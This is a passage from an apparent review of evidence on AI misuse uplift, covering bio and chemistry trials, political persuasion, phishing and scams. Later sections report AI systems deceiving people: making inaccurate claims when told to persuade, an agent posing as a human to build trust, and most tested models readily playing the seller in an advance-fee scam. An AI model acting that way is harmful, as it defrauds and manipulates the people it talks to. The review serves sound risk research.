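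Anthropic reported a small chemistry trial when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did better, and their plans were plausible on paper, but the model could not solve the problems of scaling them up. It also made arithmetic errors that users had to catch.

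Anthropic describes the chemists' uplift as significant but does not publish their scores. The groups had seven and three people, so there are 21 possible pairs with one person from each group. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level on a standard test that compares ranks, the person with the model would have to do better in at least 20 of those pairs. The trial is useful because there is so little evidence on chemistry, but it is too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

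OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent trial of its GPT-6 models.

### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic has also tested whether a model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. In a test of Mythos 5, six biologists each teamed up with someone experienced in using language models, and each team designed a defence against a hypothetical plant disease. Three teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease, and the biologists in the other three were generalists. All six teams had the model, so the test compared specialists with generalists and did not measure how much the model helps beyond what the internet already provides.

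Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams finished in 16 hours work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might replace rare expertise. But if specialist knowledge made no difference and the teams finished in random order, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is compatible with the model either closing the gap between generalists and specialists completely or only narrowing it.

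Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, and this time two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams. But graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing technical problems that the model had missed. The two rounds suggest that the model removes much of the difference between trained biologists on a written design task. They provide little evidence about novices, because every team included a biologist with a PhD.

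Progress since then has been gradual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several of its main weaknesses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest versions on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from another team exercise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the same estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists wrote the best one.

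In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, and 14 of 16 said the same in another. These answers show that participants valued the help, but they are a poor substitute for a control group, because people find it hard to judge what they would have done without a tool they have just used for two days.

Mowshowitz agrees that the new model probably stays below Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would cross it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September evidence, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion, but objects that it depends heavily on the opinions of what may be fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic did not ask outsiders to check it. The small numbers matter because the experts disagreed.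 Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero.

### Why the trials disagree

Better models probably explain much of the difference between the 2024 trials and the later ones. A novice who copies a model's answers gains little if most of them are wrong, and models since GPT-4 have scored far higher on the relevant exams. But no published trial isolates this effect, because the later studies also changed the tasks, the participants and the marking.

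Refusals also affect the results. They hindered RAND's participants, while Anthropic removes most safeguards before its trials. Zhang and colleagues used models with ordinary safeguards and found that 89.6% of participants with access to the models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This does not fully support their conclusion that safeguards barely hinder misuse, because many of the exam questions concern standard laboratory methods, which developers may not have intended to block. Newer products are also more restrictive. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

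The participants' background affects both how much they can gain and how well they can use the model. Zhang's novices started at about 5%, which left them much room to improve. Trained biologists start higher and have less room to improve, but they ask better questions. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Anthropic's scientific fellows, who were new to the testing, had to draw on their subject knowledge to get useful answers.

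The most important difference may be how the trials are marked. In an exam, each additional right answer raises the score, so a model that is right half the time can raise a novice's score substantially. A plan with 18 critical points, however, gets no closer to working until nearly all of them are right. The same model can therefore produce a large uplift in one trial and no workable plans in another.

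## Trials of AI help in a real laboratory

In a laboratory trial, researchers can test the product directly, for example by counting living cells or sequencing DNA, whereas graders of a written plan have to judge whether it would work. A laboratory trial also covers things that a plan leaves out, such as handling equipment and recovering from a failed experiment. These trials can take months to set up, and very few exist. The largest is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the research non-profit Active Site published in February 2026.

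### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Of these, 81% were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between late June and late August 2025.

An independent statistician randomly divided them into two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, but Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that filter hazardous requests switched off. Four people in the control group later admitted to some use of AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

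Five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first, a warm-up, was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce a virus. The fifth was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. For safety, Active Site used adeno-associated virus, which cannot reproduce on its own. It is also generally simpler to build than influenza.

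Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists checked whether each sample met the required standard without knowing which group it came from.

These conditions were harder than real life in that participants could not post on forums, message anyone or study the tasks at home. They were easier in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. Active Site also supplied the DNA for the virus task, so people could attempt it even if their own cloning had failed. Completing the core tasks therefore meant passing three separate tests, which is easier than completing one project from start to finish.

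### More progress, but no more finishers

Before the trial, Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks as its main measure. One fewer person completed all three in the group with models than in the group without them.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
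| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The clearest sign of help was in cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). But Active Site tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be nearly one in five.

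About half of the models' apparent advantage in virus production came from the preceding task, cell culture, which people had to pass before they could attempt to make the virus. Among those who passed, about 26% of the group with models produced the virus, compared with 21% of the control group.

Active Site also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with AI models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had to complete the steps in order, so an early lead would carry over to later steps. A statistical model that accounted for the order put the probability that AI helped people progress between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

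After seeing the results, Active Site analyzed all five tasks together and estimated that models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit is more likely than not, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

### What the trial can rule out

The P value for the main result was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, luck alone would have produced at least four finishers in the group with models about 76% of the time. The P value is not the probability that models are useless. So few participants finished that two more successes would have put the group with models ahead, at 7.8%.

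Active Site had expected many more people to finish. It chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The low completion rates made the trial much less sensitive than planned. A normal approximation gives a rough idea of the smallest rise that it had an 80% chance of detecting:

rise = 2.49 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

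where p₁ is the success rate without models, p₂ is the rate with them, and n is the number of people in each group. The multiplier combines the 5% significance level of a one-sided test (1.65) with the 80% chance of detection (0.84). If n is 76 and p₁ is 6.6%, the two sides balance when p₂ is about 20%. Models would have had to triple the completion rate before the trial could be relied on to notice.

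By Active Site's own calculations, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as half of all novices finishing with a model's help, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

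A moderate effect might still matter a lot. If completion really rose from 6.6% to 13%, twice as many people could do the work. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this would need about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as Active Site had in each group.

Few people finished all three tasks, partly because each added task lowers the chance of finishing them all. If success at one core task had been unrelated to success at the others, only one or two people in each group would have finished all three. Nine people did in total, so the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Some of them would probably have done well with or without a model, which makes the model's effect even harder to see with so few finishers.

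### Bad advice

Models had passed difficult biology exams by the time of the trial, yet they helped novices less than most experts and forecasters had predicted. One explanation is that much of the advice was wrong, and Active Site found signs of this in participants' conversations with the models. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants with access to a model asked for their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

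In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a closer reading of the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focused on the choice of DNA pieces for the cloning task. Participants could make this choice at a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces each person had used in their last attempt, because many people who requested the right pieces had also requested others and then used a wrong combination. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which suggested that choosing the pieces was easy and that the difficulty lay in the physical work.

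| Stage of the cloning task | People in the group with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Dividing by the earlier count of 56 instead would give a success rate of 21% for the physical work, so the novices may have been about twice as good at that work as they had seemed. But the 29 were probably more careful or more able than the other participants, who might have done worse than 41% even with the right design.

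Another 17 people never requested materials. Bad advice at this step cannot explain why they stopped, although it may have discouraged some of them earlier. These figures cover only people with models. In the control group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning without AI advice, nearly the same rate as people with models. The models' errors can explain why the models gave no advantage, but the similar rates suggest that the task was about as difficult for people using the internet as for people using models.

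### Tacit knowledge

The other explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under their supervision. Laboratories also differ in their equipment and supplies, so even a good written procedure may need adjusting, and a model trained on every written procedure may not be able to explain why one failed in a particular laboratory.

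Some evidence from the trial supports this view. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a movement or a healthy cell looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

People in the group with models wrote an average of 23 prompts a day. Those who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This result is hard to interpret, because people may ask more questions when an experiment is going badly, but it does suggest that more time with the same chatbot would not have been enough for everyone.

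Some biosecurity researchers think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as protection against misuse. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak make this case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty, including muscle memory, unwritten expert judgement and knowledge a team holds collectively, and they estimate how long each kind takes to learn.

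| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a serious obstacle for novices, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn each year. The times in the table come from the scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, and the trial partly confirms them. Active Site had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group managed it within eight weeks without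 a mentor or a model.

The low success rates for cloning and virus production are harder to fit into this argument. Both tasks are routine for trained biologists, but most novices failed them. Time was one reason, since eight weeks is at the short end of some of the estimates in the table. A person with a year might do much better, but an eight-week trial cannot measure that.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work, but not how often such people succeed, because it was chosen for its success. Making an explosive also requires different skills from growing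 a virus.

Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the trial. Bad advice mattered most in cloning, where a wrong choice at the computer could ruin every later step. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable design still failed, and the transcripts alone do not show how much of this was due to clumsiness, bad luck or poor troubleshooting. The two problems also overlap, because bad advice did more damage to novices than it would have to experienced biologists, who would have rejected some of it.

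### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts. Newer models also cope better with badly written prompts, which matters because novices often leave out details an expert would include. The researchers conclude that a new trial could show greater uplift.

A rough calculation suggests that better advice on cloning might have doubled the number of people who completed all three core tasks. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. Four of the original 12 completed all three core tasks. If a third of the 25 had done the same, about eight people would have finished, or 10% of the group. A trial of the same size would have only about a one-in-five chance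 of detecting that change.

The true gain could be larger if newer models also gave better help with virus production or with failed experiments. It could be smaller if the people who chose badly were also worse at the physical work. Users must also ask the right question, believe the answer and carry it out. In the computer trials, novices with models often scored well below the models alone. A model that correctly answers a question from an old transcript could have helped at that point, but what the person would have done next is unknown.

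Active Site plans to reuse its method as models improve. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so it is still unknown how much the better advice helps in laboratory work.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more.

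On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, the totals were four with the model and three without. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without.

The result favors the model but is very uncertain. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a lead of at least three to one about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but it may have hidden failures that would have stopped someone working alone.

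The observations of how people worked may be more useful than the scores. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Participants also found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. Using o1 with its "deep research" mode seemed to solve the button problem, but its answers were sometimes so long that reading them slowed people down.

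The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a model cannot add much where most people succeed without it. Such a task can reveal a dramatic improvement, but the Active Site trial shows that if nearly everyone in both groups fails, it cannot distinguish a modest improvement from none. The researchers also suggest dividing a procedure into segments and letting people attempt each one even after failing the one before, which helps with this problem because each segment provides its own comparison.

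### The practical problems of running trials

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a post for METR by one of the trial's senior researchers. That is comparable to the cost of a major biology exam for models. The post puts SecureBio's virology exam at roughly $0.4 million and the LAB-Bench question set at $2.9 million. Evaluators can rerun an exam on each new model at little cost, but a trial needs new participants every time.

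Timing is a more serious problem than money. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, and participants gained access to two of them partway through. The post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, independently of any release, and using the results to check whether quick exams are still a good guide.

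This would leave a gap of several months in which a model could be more helpful than anyone knew. The post describes that risk as acceptable for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten safeguards later. This reasoning fails for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The post also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to build and test.

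Repeated trials would also benefit from Active Site's baseline for how many unaided novices succeed, since experts had disagreed widely about that number. The post gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Another trial of the same size would be unlikely to detect a rise much smaller than that, so earlier signs of improvement would have to come from individual tasks and steps.

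According to the post, trials may underestimate what models can do outside the laboratory, because participants may lack practice and other developers can take months to build useful tools around a new model. A trial could also overestimate the effect on a real project, because it supplies the laboratory and materials. It is unknown which error is larger.

### Novices or experts?

Some biosecurity researchers object that novices are the wrong people to study. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior government biodefence researcher. Someone with training also asks better questions and can spot bad advice, so a new model is likely to help experts before it helps novices. Governments that wait for a trial in which novices succeed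 may learn of the danger years too late.

The main reply is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million wanted to cause an epidemic, whatever their education, there would be 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but an expected 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. The PhDs would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as an average member of the public.

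That is a high bar, but the comparison assumes that intent to cause harm is unrelated to training. People who want to cause harm can study biology or recruit someone who has. An average member of the public may also be much less capable than Active Site's participants, many of whom were already studying biology. If the public's chance of success is close to zero, even a very large number of novices adds little risk, but raising that chance slightly could matter more than helping experts further. Trials of novices are therefore worth running, but a null result in them is weak evidence that a model gives trained biologists no dangerous help.

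Testing experts is harder because they vary more than novices do, from recent graduates to professors with 20 years' experience. One solution is to compare each scientist's performance with and without the model, as Zhang and colleagues did with the novices who took exams, but the two sets of tasks would have to be equally difficult. Recruitment is another obstacle. METR's post also points out that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and recommends piloting designs for expert trials now.

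When OpenAI announced its work with Los Alamos, it planned to test experts as well as novices, but the published pilot included only novices. No published controlled trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with laboratory work.

The closest evidence comes from demonstrations. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard cloning procedure that made it 79 times as efficient, with trained scientists doing the physical work. The scientists confirmed the gain in three repeat experiments. But no comparison group tried to improve the procedure without the model, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain scientists could have achieved on their own. A more efficient procedure also saves a competent laboratory time and material, which is different from enabling people to do work they couldn't do before.

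Automation could eventually make the difference between novices and experts matter less, because a user of an automated laboratory needs much less manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and coordinate the machines that carry them out. People still had to build AutoDNA, prepare and replenish its supplies, and deal with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals, and the researchers did not test whether it let novices do work that novices could not otherwise do.

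## Experiments on persuasion, scams and phishing

In the laboratory trials, a model's advice was useful only if a novice could carry it out by hand. Persuasion and fraud rely mostly on text, which models write fluently, so experiments can come much closer to the harmful act. Researchers can let a model argue with someone and see whether that person changes their mind, gives money or clicks on a link. The results carry over to the real world more directly than those of a biology exam, provided that the intended audience reads the messages and replies. Most experiments pay people to take part, which avoids the problem of messages being ignored.

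### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a model that argues for one side, and then rate it again. A control group has a conversation about something neutral, because people sometimes change an answer merely because someone asks twice. The persuasive effect is

effect = (average final rating after persuasion) − (average final rating in the control group),

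and researchers give it in percentage points. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move at all. It does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

Some experiments also include human persuaders, who argue for the same positions under the same conditions.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes and shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word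 written message.

Several other factors raised the effect.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

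The small gain from personal information is reassuring, since many people had feared that models would find the perfect argument for each voter. But choosing among drafts made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is less reassuring because it means persuasive models are not limited to the richest companies.

Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. But their claims also became less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

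The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation is that a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce many claims.

### Models against debaters and canvassers

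Those experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series that included five groups of human persuaders and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The series covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human.

The researchers gave the humans many advantages. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

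| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the models' average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

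Most of the models' lead came from writing faster and at greater length. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The experiment may exaggerate the model's advantage over a well-organised human campaign, because the platform blocked copying and pasting, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers could work faster. But a campaign can run thousands of model conversations at once, so even a model that only matched an expert would make a large difference.

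Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. They were about as likely to think a partner had lied whether a small or large share of the partner's claims were inaccurate. The accuracy of a persuasive model therefore depends mainly on whoever builds and runs it.

### From opinions to actions

Changing an answer on a survey takes almost no effort, so researchers have also measured what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

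Arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies, while a mixture of all of them raised it by 23.7. In each study, a condition's effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing. The two effects could still be related, because one study compared 15 conditions and the other only eight, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 or 0.7, respectively, to be significant. Still, a model's score in an opinion experiment is a doubtful guide to how well it would get people to act.

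The models changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Getting supporters to act can decide a close election, but it is a different ability from winning over opponents, and a test of opinions alone would not measure it.

One experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but giving away part of a small, unexpected bonus is much easier than giving away savings.

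Companies that run AI assistants may have an easier route to influence, because people already ask the assistants for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 people choose a book to keep. When a model promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search engine, which is about what chance would produce. Most people did not notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. The experiment shows that assistants are better at steering customers than a list of search results, but it did not compare them with human salespeople.

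### Manipulation and false beliefs

Persuasion is often legitimate, so Google DeepMind tests separately for manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group read one-sided information cards, another talked to a model with a hidden goal, and a third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

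The model had the most influence when people chose between investment funds and the least when they chose between health supplements. On one health measure, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures. A reassuring result on one subject or in one country may therefore not hold elsewhere.

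In the conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. Software can easily count manipulative phrases, but the count is a poor substitute for measuring what people do. The study compared the model only with cards, so it cannot show whether Gemini manipulates people better than a human would.

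Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Very large changes in belief were more common when the models weakened it, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. Models instructed to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Someone running an open-weight model could avoid both protections.

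Models without a persuasive goal appear much less worrying. The UK AI Security Institute compared people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. The danger in the other experiments came from instructions that people deliberately gave the models.

### Phishing emails

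Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, which used to take a person's time. Experimenters send harmless versions and count the clicks.

Early models were worse at phishing than people. In an experiment with GPT-4 and 112 participants, the model's emails had click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails by people who used psychological techniques. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, using models from 2024, in which the gap had closed. Emails by human specialists and fully automated emails both had click rates of 54%, and automated emails that a person had helped to improve reached 56%.

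That trial split only 101 participants into four groups of about 25, so a click rate of 54% could easily reflect a true rate between 34% and 74%. This makes "equal to specialists" a loose description. The participants had also signed up for targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more willing to click.

A much larger experiment had different results. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. The researchers ran open-weight models on their own computers and used information that anyone could find through a web search.

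| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Tailored by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a model with human help | 56% | not tested |
| Tailored by a person | 54% | 24.2% |

Click rates differ so much between the two experiments that only comparisons within each column are meaningful. In the larger experiment, tailoring by a model multiplied the click rate by about two and a half, to 10%, but emails tailored by people reached 24%. Although only 100 recipients got the handwritten versions, according to the security company Phishing Tackle, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Generic emails by the model and by people did about equally well, at 3.7% and 4.1%, so the model's weakness was in tailoring, not fluency.

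The models have a much clearer advantage on cost. Each automatically tailored email cost about $0.03, so each click cost about $0.30. Assuming a specialist's time costs $10 per email, each click would cost about $41, even though the specialist's emails succeed more often. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. A criminal with one valuable target would still have reason to use a human specialist, either to write the email or to improve a model's draft.

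Better models may have narrowed the gap in quality. In tests by the security company Hoxhunt, reported by SecurityWeek, AI-written spear phishing was 31% less effective than human-written spear phishing in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the threat seeming serious, and its system was probably more refined than the one in the university experiment, which deliberately used a simple attack. No published field experiment appears to have compared the leading models of late 2026 with human specialists.

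Tailoring seems to help more in phishing than in political argument, probably because employees check whether a message fits their work, whereas voters judge the argument itself. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated emails with four levels of information about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that a worker said they would click rose by 28%. Details that were wrong, vague or out of place raised suspicion, so a model that guesses badly can make its message less convincing.

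In another test, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated emails written by a model as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. Both studies measured opinions of the emails, and the American workers knew that every message was fake. People pay less attention in a crowded inbox, which might make them easier to fool or lead them to ignore the message.

### Scams that build trust

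In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks befriending someone online and gaining their trust, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, who each texted two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on models from 2024 and early 2025. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

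The agent scored higher than the human partner on overall trust. Ten volunteers (46%) did as the agent asked, compared with four (18%) for the human partner. The volunteers sent most of their messages to the agent, and several described it as attentive or a good listener.

This advantage cannot have come from long, fact-filled replies, because the agent wrote short messages after realistic delays. A model that poses as a person can't use the speed that let models beat the debaters, but in this experiment, replying patiently and always showing interest seems to have made up for that.

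The comparison has several weaknesses. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have had less interest in the conversations than a practised criminal. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the tool. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed insiders from real scam operations, who said senior staff handled the final request for money because it was too important to leave to automation.

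In the same interviews, insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Model prices have fallen since then, and a model needs no guarded building, but it saves less money for a gang that exploits forced labour than for one that pays wages.

There is other evidence that models can form bonds a scammer might exploit. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen reports that AI systems beat humans at deception. In longer studies, people sought more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

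*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), the most recent scam experiment, tested whether ten models would play the seller in a common fraud, in which someone offers an item for free and asks for the delivery fee in advance. Eight of the ten took part almost every time, though Squire made no attempt to get around their safeguards. In 1,200 simulated conversations, 737 buyers (61%) paid, at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

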